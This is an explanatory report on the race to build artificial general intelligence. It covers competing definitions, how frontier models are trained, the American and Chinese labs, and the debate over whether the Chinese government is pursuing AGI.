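# The race to build artificial general intelligence, and whether China can catch up

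## What AGI means and what a race to build it involves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people at most or all intellectual work. Several of the world's largest AI companies say building it is their goal. OpenAI and other American companies took up that goal early, as did DeepMind, which began in London and now belongs to Google. Chinese companies mostly took it up later, with less money and fewer advanced chips. Researchers and governments disagree about whether they can catch up. Part of the disagreement is over terms, because people often differ on what would count as winning "the race to AGI", and sometimes on what the competition is.

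### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which Legg co-wrote. It has since become shorthand for almost any very capable AI system, so a company that names AGI as its goal still has to define the term.

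OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This standard is demanding because the system has to work largely without supervision and beat people rather than equal them. Tying the standard to the labour market also causes problems, because some abilities that most people would count as intelligence have no clear price. In addition, a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, so a cautious regulator could keep a fully capable machine from qualifying.

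Both objections come from researchers at Google DeepMind, who prefer a series of levels to a single threshold. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade a system by its generality (how wide a range of non-physical tasks it can do) and its performance (how well it does them, compared with adults who have the relevant skill). A general system at Level 1, "Emerging", does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Level 2, "Competent", requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks; Level 3 requires the 90th and Level 4 the 99th. A Level 5 system outperforms everyone, which they call artificial superintelligence (ASI). Other writers use ASI a little more loosely, for AI that exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Morris and colleagues think Level 2 fits most existing definitions of AGI, but they put OpenAI's definition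 at Level 4.

Chinese executives tend to set the bar closer to the abilities of an ordinary professional. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI is a system with "human-level general cognitive abilities" (translated by Afra in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*). He treated this as a stage on the way to an ASI that could improve itself. Zhang Peng, who runs the Beijing lab Zhipu (now Z.ai), described a common view that AI becomes AGI when it reaches the average human level across many abilities, in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin found that Chinese labs understand AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several.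 This is one visitor's impression of many firms, and they may agree less than it suggests. According to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Chinese companies often have no shared definition even internally, and executives who talk about AGI often give a personal view.

Whether ChatGPT counted as AGI in September 2023 depended on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that year that such chatbots were already AGI, because generality is what matters and the chatbots could handle almost any topic. Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT "Competent" at short essays and simple code but only "Emerging" at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated it Level 1 overall, an "Emerging AGI", which is well short of what most people mean by AGI. It also fell far short of the definition in OpenAI's charter, since it waited for instructions and did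 not outperform people at most paid work.

The same trouble would arise with a much better system. Suppose one equals the median skilled adult at most desk work but needs a person to hand it each task. It would be a Competent AGI on the DeepMind scale, which grades autonomy separately, and would meet the average-human standard that Zhang described. But it would fail OpenAI's definition on both autonomy and performance. Two labs with identical systems could therefore announce AGI years apart, or only one might announce it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that AGI no longer seemed "like a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*.

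Burnell and colleagues propose testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and comparing the scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In March 2026 they found that the available tests still had large gaps, especially for attention, learning and social cognition. The earlier DeepMind scale used skilled adults as its comparison group, so even researchers at the same company have used two versions of "human level".

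Researchers also disagree about whether AGI needs a physical body. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their definition. Qian documents in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that many prominent Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence requires acting in the physical world and learning from the results. American labs more often expect to reach it through software, using AI that writes code and does AI research to speed up the development of its successors. Qian adds that Chinese labs vary, with DeepSeek showing no clear interest in robots and Z.ai focusing on coding.

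### How a lab makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. Zhang describes a large model as a giant matrix of numbers, called parameters. Text or images go in as numbers, and the computer multiplies and adds to produce an output. A large model can have hundreds of billions of parameters, whereas the perceptron, a learning program from the 1950s, might have two or three. Making a model means finding good values for its parameters.

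Most of that search happens in pretraining. The lab runs text through the model, which at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would keep thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks.

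Pretraining yields a model that can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Labs then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer is scored, and training shifts the parameters towards answers that score well. In one form, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, trained to imitate their preferences, scores the answers. This turned text predictors into conversational systems such as ChatGPT. In a later form, a computer checks the answer, for example by testing whether a program passes its tests. Labs used this to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists feedback training and reasoning models among the field's recent breakthroughs, together with GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that showed how much a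 lab could gain by making a model larger.

Before releasing a model, the lab tests it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and usually checks whether it could help someone do serious harm, for instance by hacking. A high benchmark score may reflect memorization if the test questions have leaked into the training data, and Burnell and colleagues point out that results also depend on the tools and software around the model.

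Deployment is the last step, and it continues for as long as the model is in use. The lab or a cloud company runs the model on its servers, and every answer takes computing power. A shortage of chips therefore limits a lab both when it trains a model and when it serves customers.

At this point the lab also decides who gets the parameters. If it publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called open-weight rather than fully open because the training data and methods may stay secret. Customers pay to send questions to a closed model, whose parameters the lab keeps. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most of the best American ones are closed, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. However, Google and OpenAI also release smaller open models, and Graylin and colleagues report that Alibaba has become more closed with some of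 its own. A rival can still collect a closed model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation.

### What the labs compete for

Compute, the computing power that labs use to train, test and run models, is the input that gets the most attention. Zhang compares it to an engine, with data as the fuel. Zhang also thinks the scarcest input keeps changing. Researchers first believed better algorithms were the key, then worried about running out of usable text on the internet, then about a shortage of chips, and some have now returned to algorithms.

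The largest new data centres draw about a gigawatt of electricity to run their chips, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Companies have to pay for all of this long before it earns them any money. Brookings puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) concedes that it looks "weird" for OpenAI to buy so much compute while its revenue is relatively small, but defends the purchases as a way to make AI cheap and plentiful.

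Companies also poach researchers from one another, sometimes with pay packages worth millions of dollars. Talent can partly substitute for hardware, because better methods achieve the same capability with less compute, which the field calls algorithmic progress. But Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs spend scarce engineering time making their models run on Chinese chips, time that a lab with plenty of Nvidia chips can spend on the models themselves.

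### Three different races

Companies race each other for customers, investors, staff and the prestige of having the best model. OpenAI's rivals include Google and Anthropic as much as anyone in China. OpenAI warned early on, in its charter, that the late stages of AGI development could become a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

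A race between countries is about national power. Amadori and colleagues call the argument that it matters who comes first the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI can do most of the work of AI research, progress no longer depends on the number of human experts. The country with the best AI would then improve it fastest, so even a small lead would grow, and the country could turn that lead into weapons against which others have no defence. If that is right, coming second would have little value. If AI research speeds up less than the doctrine predicts, or if rivals can copy what the leader does, a lead of some months would give a commercial and perhaps a military advantage, but that advantage is unlikely to be permanent.

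The remaining race is to put AI to use across an economy, in factories, hospitals, offices and phones. Here a cheap model that is good enough may be more useful than the best model. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are pursuing this kind of use rather than AGI.

These contests can have different winners. Airbnb's chief executive has said that the company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model. That is a success for Alibaba in the competition between companies, and it helps an American firm in the race to use AI. It is weak evidence of which country would reach AGI first.

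A government can care mostly about factories while its companies try to build the best model they can, and treating the government and company contests as one has misled people in both directions. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the US–China race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" because Beijing is focused on long-term development. That is a fair warning against attributing a company's ambitions to a government. But some readers went on to infer that Chinese labs were neglecting the frontier, and a later article in The Wire China describes their surprise in 2026 at two state-of-the-art Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2.

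### How AGI became a company goal

When Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, human-level AI was a fringe aim. OpenAI followed in 2015. According to Zhang, it concentrated on reinforcement learning until about 2018, then turned to language models based on the Transformer, a design Google researchers had published in 2017. GPT-3 persuaded Zhang and colleagues in Beijing that the method might be a turning point. The public noticed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few years companies as large as Meta were announcing superintelligence as a goal.

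In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes it as the first Chinese model that observers widely saw as a credible breakthrough at the frontier. The next month Wu called AGI Alibaba's "primary objective" (Fortune, 2025). Afra considers Wu's September speech the first serious case for superintelligence from a major Chinese technology company. The editor of ChinaTalk, the newsletter that republished Afra's essay, thought Wu was sincere but suspected that the rise in Alibaba's share price was a bigger part of the explanation.

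Chinese AI research nonetheless dates back to at least the 1980s, when Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University was a pioneer of the country's work on AI with physical bodies, according to Qian. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its priorities then were narrow applications such as facial recognition and industrial automation, according to the sceptical side in a debate that ChinaTalk staged in early 2025. But some Chinese researchers were thinking about AGI before ChatGPT was released. Scientists in Beijing had proposed their own route to it by 2021, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Zhang Peng says AGI was Zhipu's goal from its founding.

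China is a newer contender in the more limited sense that it began serious work on very large language models only after OpenAI had shown that they were worth the expense. Its large companies then put AGI at the centre of their plans, and its labs produced models that the rest of the world regarded as frontier work.

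## The laboratories that say they are building AGI

Before ChatGPT, the people who said they were working on AGI were scattered around the world, mostly in small groups, and few of them were in China. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, twice tried to list them all. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic effort based in Lausanne. Six projects were in China, all of them small, though some belonged to organisations with the resources to expand them quickly.

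Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) and found 72 projects in 37 countries. Almost all of the increase over the earlier count came from better searching. Using the new methods, they found that 70 projects had been active in 2017. Of those 70, 57 were still active, and another 15 had started since. Five of the 72 were in China, and six operated in both China and the United States. About half belonged to private companies. No government seemed to be running a large project of its own, military or civilian.

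Both surveys relied on public information, and the 2020 search was mainly in English, so the totals are minimums. The 2020 survey does not include Zhipu, for example, which grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019.

Anyone can announce an AGI project, so a new count on the same terms might well exceed 72. Far fewer groups can afford to train a frontier model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. No university group has anywhere near that much computing power. Of the four largest projects in 2020, OpenAI and DeepMind are still near the front, while the other two, both brain-research efforts in Lausanne, have no part in today's competition. Most of OpenAI and DeepMind's present rivals either did not exist in 2020 or had not yet started on large language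 models.

| Lab | Origin | Owner or main backers | Main model or family, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Non-profit, 2015 | OpenAI Foundation (control), Microsoft | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | London start-up, 2010 | Alphabet | Gemini 4 |
| Anthropic | Former OpenAI staff, 2021 | Founders (votes), Amazon, Google | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| xAI | Elon Musk, 2023 | SpaceX | Grok 4 |
| Meta | Social media company | Listed company | Muse Spark |
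| DeepSeek | Hedge fund, 2023 | Liang Wenfeng, Tencent | DeepSeek V4 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Tsinghua University, 2019 | Listed in Hong Kong | GLM-5.2 |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up, 2023 | Private investors, including Alibaba | Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Start-up, 2021 | Listed in Hong Kong | MiniMax M series |
| StepFun | Start-up, 2023 | Private and state-backed investors | Step series |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud company | Listed company | Qwen |
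| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok's Chinese sister app | Private company | Doubao; Seedance for video |
| Tencent | Games and messaging company | Listed company | Hunyuan |
| Meituan | Food-delivery company | Listed company | LongCat 2.0 |
| Xiaomi | Phone and appliance maker | Listed company | MiMo |

### The American labs

OpenAI says in *Our structure* that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The organisation added a for-profit arm in 2019 to pay for its research, and in October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue its stated mission as well as profit. At that point the original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares and Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors.

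In its US tax filing for 2022, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* By late 2025 it had dropped both "safely" and the clause about money. This is weaker evidence of a new aim than it looks, because the new wording is almost word for word the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter. The mission also has some legal force. To keep the attorneys general of California and Delaware from blocking its restructuring, OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), from a campaign critical of the restructuring, calls this the most important of the 20 concessions the company made.

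In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he ended the GPT-6 Astra briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reports that he left it to users to decide whether Astra itself qualified. If Brockman is right, OpenAI has won the race by its own definition, but neither it nor anyone else has acted as though the race were over. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November, Brockman and Sam Altman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

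DeepMind's founders used to sum up their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Larry Page, then head of Google, had told Demis Hassabis he could spend his best years raising Google-sized sums or start using Google's money at once. Hassabis agreed to sell, and later complained that he had become just another employee. This account comes from ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

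In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He is to study the effects of AGI on society. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab, and a source told Reuters that Google's Gemini models would probably become more product-oriented under him. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left with several colleagues to start a company in which Google will invest.

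Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote instead of "powerful AI", which he compared to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That is more than most definitions of AGI require, so Anthropic belongs on any list of contenders. The company went public on 19 November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that the two shareholders rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models while selling AI of their own. They have little say in how Anthropic is run, because their shares generally carry no votes and the filing projected that a company belonging to the founders would hold 50.1% of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

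Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to "understand the true nature of the universe", and it has been part of SpaceX, his rocket company, since February 2026. That motto doesn't mention AGI, but in October 2025 Musk gave the forthcoming Grok 5 model a 10% chance of reaching it. Mark Zuckerberg announced in 2025 that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. He meant an assistant that knows its user well and helps with that person's own aims, which is the least demanding use of "superintelligence" among the big American companies. He contrasted this with labs that want to automate all valuable work.

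Some newer companies have nothing to sell yet. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. Investors in such companies are betting almost entirely on the stated goal.

### The Chinese labs

DeepSeek's parent is High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, reported that the fund named its new AI organisation in May 2023 and said it would work on real human-level AI. The best-known statement of the goal came in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The interviewer asked Liang Wenfeng, the founder, why DeepSeek had redesigned its models' internal structure when most Chinese companies copied Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Liang replied that Llama was a sensible choice for anyone who wanted to get an application out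 quickly. "But our destination is AGI", he said, which meant finding structures that got more capability out of limited resources.

Liang took the same position with investors in 2026, when DeepSeek first sought outside money. He told them that AGI came before short-term commercialisation and that the models would stay open, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*. He kept control of the company by leading the round himself, Jiang and Chen explain in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*. A national AI fund also invested.

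The heads of the other start-ups talk in much the same way. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) quotes several of them. Zhang Peng of Z.ai says the company's original purpose was to explore "what AGI ultimately is". Yang Zhilin chose the name Moonshot because he wanted a moonshot attempt at AGI. Yan Junjie of MiniMax wants to reach AGI with models that handle images, sound and text together, and StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, has argued for a similar route. Chan also finds that Chinese executives who talk about AGI do not offer the very short timelines common in the United States. They also talk less about safety. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's mission statement is about curiosity and does not mention safety or the stakes for humanity.

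AGI competes with many other plans at the big internet companies. ByteDance set up Seed Edge, a programme for long-term AGI research, in 2025, but its best-known model abroad is Seedance, which makes video. Tencent hired a prominent OpenAI researcher to lead its AI science, and uses its own models across its games and messaging businesses.

Two newer entrants, the phone and appliance maker Xiaomi and the food delivery company Meituan, released their first MiMo and LongCat models, respectively, in 2025. Within a year, Xiaomi's MiMo models accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips, reached OpenRouter's top three in June 2026. These figures reflect developers' usage, which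 depends on price as well as capability.

Some people in Chinese AI doubt that AGI is close or worth organising a company around. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, said in Paris in May 2024 that it was more than ten years away, and later that year he said in Shanghai that models were worth nothing without applications. Li made the forecast before reasoning models appeared, and it now looks much less likely to hold, but his point about applications doesn't depend on it. Afra heard similar doubts lower down the industry in 2025 and described a "faith gap" in which Chinese technologists talked about AGI all the time without believing in it.

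### Eddie Wu's case for superintelligence

The fullest statement about AGI from a large Chinese company is a speech Alibaba's Eddie Wu gave in Hangzhou in September 2025. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu says AGI "now appears inevitable" and would free people from 80% of routine work. He spends most of the speech on what comes after AGI.

Wu divides progress towards ASI into three stages. In the first, AI learns from the text people have written. In the second, which he thought had already begun, it acts on people's behalf. A person sets the goal, and the AI breaks it into steps, uses software tools and writes any code it needs. Wu calls better coding a necessary step towards AGI, since an AI that can program can in theory build whatever tool a task requires.

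In the third stage AI improves itself, and Wu sets two conditions. The first is raw data from the physical world. He argues that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, coding and writing because people had already put everything relevant into text. In other fields it has to work from second-hand summaries, such as the customer surveys a carmaker uses to plan next year's model. He thinks an AI with all the data from the cars themselves could design a far better one. The second condition is that models learn continuously from use, and eventually build their own training systems and redesign themselves. He says progress will then speed up beyond anything people can imagine.

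Wu gives no date for the third stage and little argument that the two conditions would be enough. A model with perfect data about cars might design excellent cars without being any better at designing models. Still, Wu's account of self-improvement is similar to what American labs describe, with more weight on data from the physical world.

Wu also predicts that large models will replace today's operating systems and run on perhaps five or six giant cloud platforms worldwide. He says Alibaba intends to own one of them, and that its data centres will use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. He also says its Qwen models will be the "Android" of the AI era, open for others to build on. That same day, Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, its most capable model so far, through its own cloud and chat services.

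All this suits a company that sells cloud computing, but the speech also carried some political risk, which makes it more likely that Wu was sincere. Afra recounts that regulators cancelled the stock-market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate in 2020 after Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised them in public, and that Chinese technology companies avoided grand visions for years afterwards. Wu evidently judged that it was safe to offer one again.

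### Mistral and the national models

Most labs outside the United States and China have goals other than AGI. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI and compared talk about it to talk of creating God. Mistral sells open-weight models to European businesses that prefer not to share their data with American companies. Cohere, in Toronto, offers companies models they can run privately, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, which also surveys Asian and Gulf models.

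Governments have similar reasons for backing their own models. The Falcon models, from a state research institute in Abu Dhabi, focus on Arabic and on uses in the region. In 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to build domestic models and asked them to reach 95% of the performance of the leading foreign ones. That target makes sense for a country that wants control over a technology it depends on, but it would be an unlikely one for a lab trying to reach AGI first.

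In Japan, Preferred Networks adapts its PLaMo models for finance, healthcare and manufacturing, and Rakuten builds its models mainly for Japanese speakers. Sakana, founded by former Google researchers, says its Fugu Ultra system can match Anthropic's Mythos by combining interchangeable models from American labs. This approach leaves Sakana dependent on the labs it would have to beat. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, the Japanese businessman most committed to superintelligence, has pursued it largely by investing in OpenAI.

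### A few leaders and many contenders

Gul argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete at the American frontier, while in China "dozens of companies" produce competitive models. No single failure could therefore end China's effort, and outsiders find it hard to guess where the next strong model will come from. Gul doubts that any one Chinese company will overtake the Americans on every measure, but several might each overtake them in one area, as ByteDance has in video.

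The contrast is real, but Gul exaggerates it by counting only frontier companies in America, which gives three, while counting every company with competitive models in China, which gives dozens. Gul's article names seven American companies that build their own models, including Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and at least fifteen Chinese ones. That is still a big difference, though much smaller than dozens against three. The Chinese models that persuaded outsiders in 2025 and 2026 that China had reached the frontier came from a handful of labs, above all DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

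The Chinese field is also shrinking. Graylin and colleagues report that more than 100 models were on show at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2025, and far fewer a year later. The Chinese press nicknamed the most promising start-ups of 2023 and 2024 the "six little tigers": Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Two of the six had reportedly stopped pretraining their own models before the end of 2024.

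Liang seems to regard the crowding as a weakness. In a transcript of his four-hour meeting with investors in May 2026, which leaked that July, he says the United States has "maybe three" companies building foundation models and China has far too many, all doing the same thing with resources spread thin. He expects three or four to remain in real competition. Parts of the transcript appear in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. Liang has not confirmed it, but *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next fundraising round days after the remarks went viral, which suggests that the transcript is at least close to what he said. He also has some reason to consider the other companies unnecessary, because he runs one that would expect to survive.

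Whether Gul or Liang is right depends on what the next advance needs. If it needs an unusual idea, fifteen teams have more chances of finding it than three. If it needs a training run that only the largest computing clusters can handle, three companies could have enough chips to do it, while the same chips split among fifteen may never be enough for any of them.

The companies are also less independent than a count of them suggests. Google competes with Anthropic and is set to own 13.7% of it. Tencent builds its own models and was the largest outside investor in DeepSeek's first round, according to the investment-research firm Sacra. Alibaba trains Qwen and has invested in Moonshot. In both countries, a large company may still profit from a rival's model if its own disappoints.

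### Whether the goal shows in what a lab does

In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found so many projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed no other sign of doing so that they put them in a separate appendix. The labs in the table all train large models, so they easily pass the test of showing some other sign. It is more useful to look for things a lab gives up for the sake of AGI that a company interested only in revenue would have no reason to give up.

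DeepSeek does best on this test. For its first three years, it took no outside money and put research ahead of applications. ChinaTalk infers from the leaked minutes that DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products in 2025, having barely maintained them, and kept them only because their users were loyal. Its researchers spend at least half their working time on projects they choose themselves. Liang says in the transcript that each model's first purpose is to help DeepSeek build the next one faster, which he calls "the fastest route to AGI". He wants to solve continual learning first, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training, and admits that nobody has a working method yet.

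Even so, DeepSeek has become more like the other laboratories. The journalist who interviewed Liang in 2024 admired it as the only one of seven start-ups to have given up on "wanting it all", meaning building both models and applications. In the 2026 transcript, when an investor asks how he will balance research against shareholders' demands, Liang answers, "we want it all". He expects business customers to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars that year. He says that if technical progress stopped, the company could support itself by selling access to its models.

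The American leaders are harder to judge this way because they have given up less. OpenAI sells its newest models as tools for office work, and the headline promise of *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is "a new standard for professional work". OpenAI also used other AI models to help supervise Astra's training, which one would expect of a lab trying to automate its own research, but which would also be a good way to cut costs. At Google, the changes of August 2026 moved the lab's best-known believer in AGI away from daily management and put someone closer to the cloud business in charge.

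It is hard to tell whether labs believe their mission statements, largely because pursuing AGI and earning revenue currently require the same work. Wu considers coding a necessary step towards AGI, and Liang puts coding agents ahead of other products, partly because they speed up DeepSeek's own research. Coding agents are also among the things businesses will pay most for, so a lab interested only in revenue would also be building them in 2026.

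A company does not need a founder with Liang's convictions to produce a strong model, as Meituan's LongCat shows. Conviction would matter more if investors lost patience or if the next step took years of research with nothing to sell, because Meituan could then return to food delivery and Alibaba would still have its cloud business.

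## Whether the Chinese government is trying to build AGI

A lab whose investors lose patience might still carry on if its government wanted AGI enough to fund it. China's government wants the country to lead in AI, but specialists disagree about whether it also wants AGI or mainly wants useful AI in as many workplaces as possible. Their evidence is a handful of official phrases and the government's decisions about chips, data centres and open models. Both are less clear than the people who cite them tend to suggest.

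### The case that AGI is a state goal

Matthew Johnson made the fullest case that China has a state AGI project in an October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation. He thinks that AGI research and the use of AI in the economy support each other. In his account, useful products bring growth, revenue and public support, while breakthroughs at the frontier free China from dependence on foreign technology and open the way to AGI under Chinese control. Many commentators had assumed that Beijing must choose between the two, and concluded that it had chosen economic uses because official documents mention factories and hospitals so often. The state builds computing centres, funds competitions and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply the breakthroughs on a large scale.

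If Johnson is right, a long list of documents about ordinary applications is not evidence for or against an AGI programme, but Johnson sometimes treats such documents as evidence for one. In 2018, for instance, Xi Jinping urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontiers". Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI but holds that the speech presupposed it, although any leader who wanted strong basic research could have given the same speech.

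In the debate that ChinaTalk staged in early 2025, a character called the Believer offers some better evidence. Gao Wen, a scientist who heads a state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that February that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". "Strong AI" is an older name for AI with human-level abilities. Gao called AI the "strategic commanding height" of great-power competition. The Believer also points out that prominent Chinese figures have worried in public that AGI could threaten human existence, which suggests they think it is possible.

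### The case that Beijing wants a general-purpose technology

Writing four months after Johnson, Kyle Chan noted in the newsletter High Capacity that the heads of Chinese labs talk about AGI constantly, while the officials who oversee them hardly mention it. Chan thinks this is because policymakers regard AI as something like electricity or the internet. Nobody "won" the internet, and the countries that gained most were the ones that used it well. The government's current AI programme closely resembles its "Internet+" programme of 2015, which pushed industries and public services to go online.

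Chan also thinks that Chinese officials are unsure whether today's methods lead to AGI, and that they see less danger in coming second. People in Washington often assume that the first country to reach AGI would have a permanent advantage. In China, many people think Chinese companies could quickly copy the achievement and perhaps improve on it. A government that believed this would have little reason to rush, even if it badly wanted AGI.

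The Wire China similarly reports that most of the leadership's influential advisers regard current AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI, and that it is unclear whether the top leaders consider AGI desirable.

The Skeptic, ChinaTalk's other debater, points to regulation. Baidu had a demonstration version of its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for rules and a licence before it could offer it to the public. A government that thought every month counted would probably have moved faster. But a lab waiting for a licence could still do research and train its next model. The Skeptic also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer replies that a government in a race might well say that. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic the winner on government policy, but warned that the evidence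 came from early 2025 and could soon be out of date.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race to AGI between the United States and China is largely a Western story. American companies are racing one another, and they and their political allies have described this as a contest with Beijing, although there is little sign that the Chinese state is trying to get to AGI first. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous because it could come true. If Chinese leaders hear often enough that the United States is close to a technology that will settle the balance of power, they may decide they have to race too.

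The word "fiction" is too strong for the AI race in general. Chinese state media and commentators also talk about a "global AI race", and in July 2026 some of them told readers that Washington feared losing it, as Asia Times reported. They were referring to competition for influence and customers, through China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones. Their commentary does not contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, which is about a race to AGI.

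Song-Chun Zhu, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, rejects the idea that Americans pursue AGI while China pursues applications, or "AI plus", and blames the media for it. In remarks published by Geopolitechs, Zhu says that most company people who talk about AGI have done no deep research on it and use the term to raise money. Zhu has an interest in saying so, since the institute pursues a different method and competes with those companies for attention.

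### The official documents, from 2017 to 2026

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, the year after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. The plan listed "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among many research topics. The plan's words for "general artificial intelligence" are *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), and much of the later argument is about this term.

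*Tongyong rengong zhineng* is the standard Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence". *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary term for AI, and *tongyong* means "general", often in the sense of "usable for many purposes", as in the Chinese term for a general-purpose chip. The phrase is also the natural way to say "general-purpose AI", which could mean any system that handles many kinds of task, such as ChatGPT, rather than one that only recognises faces. English speakers can distinguish the two meanings by word order, but the Chinese order is the same for both, so readers have to work out the meaning from context. Executives can avoid the problem by using the English letters, as Liang Wenfeng did when he named AGI as DeepSeek's destination, but official documents rarely use English abbreviations.

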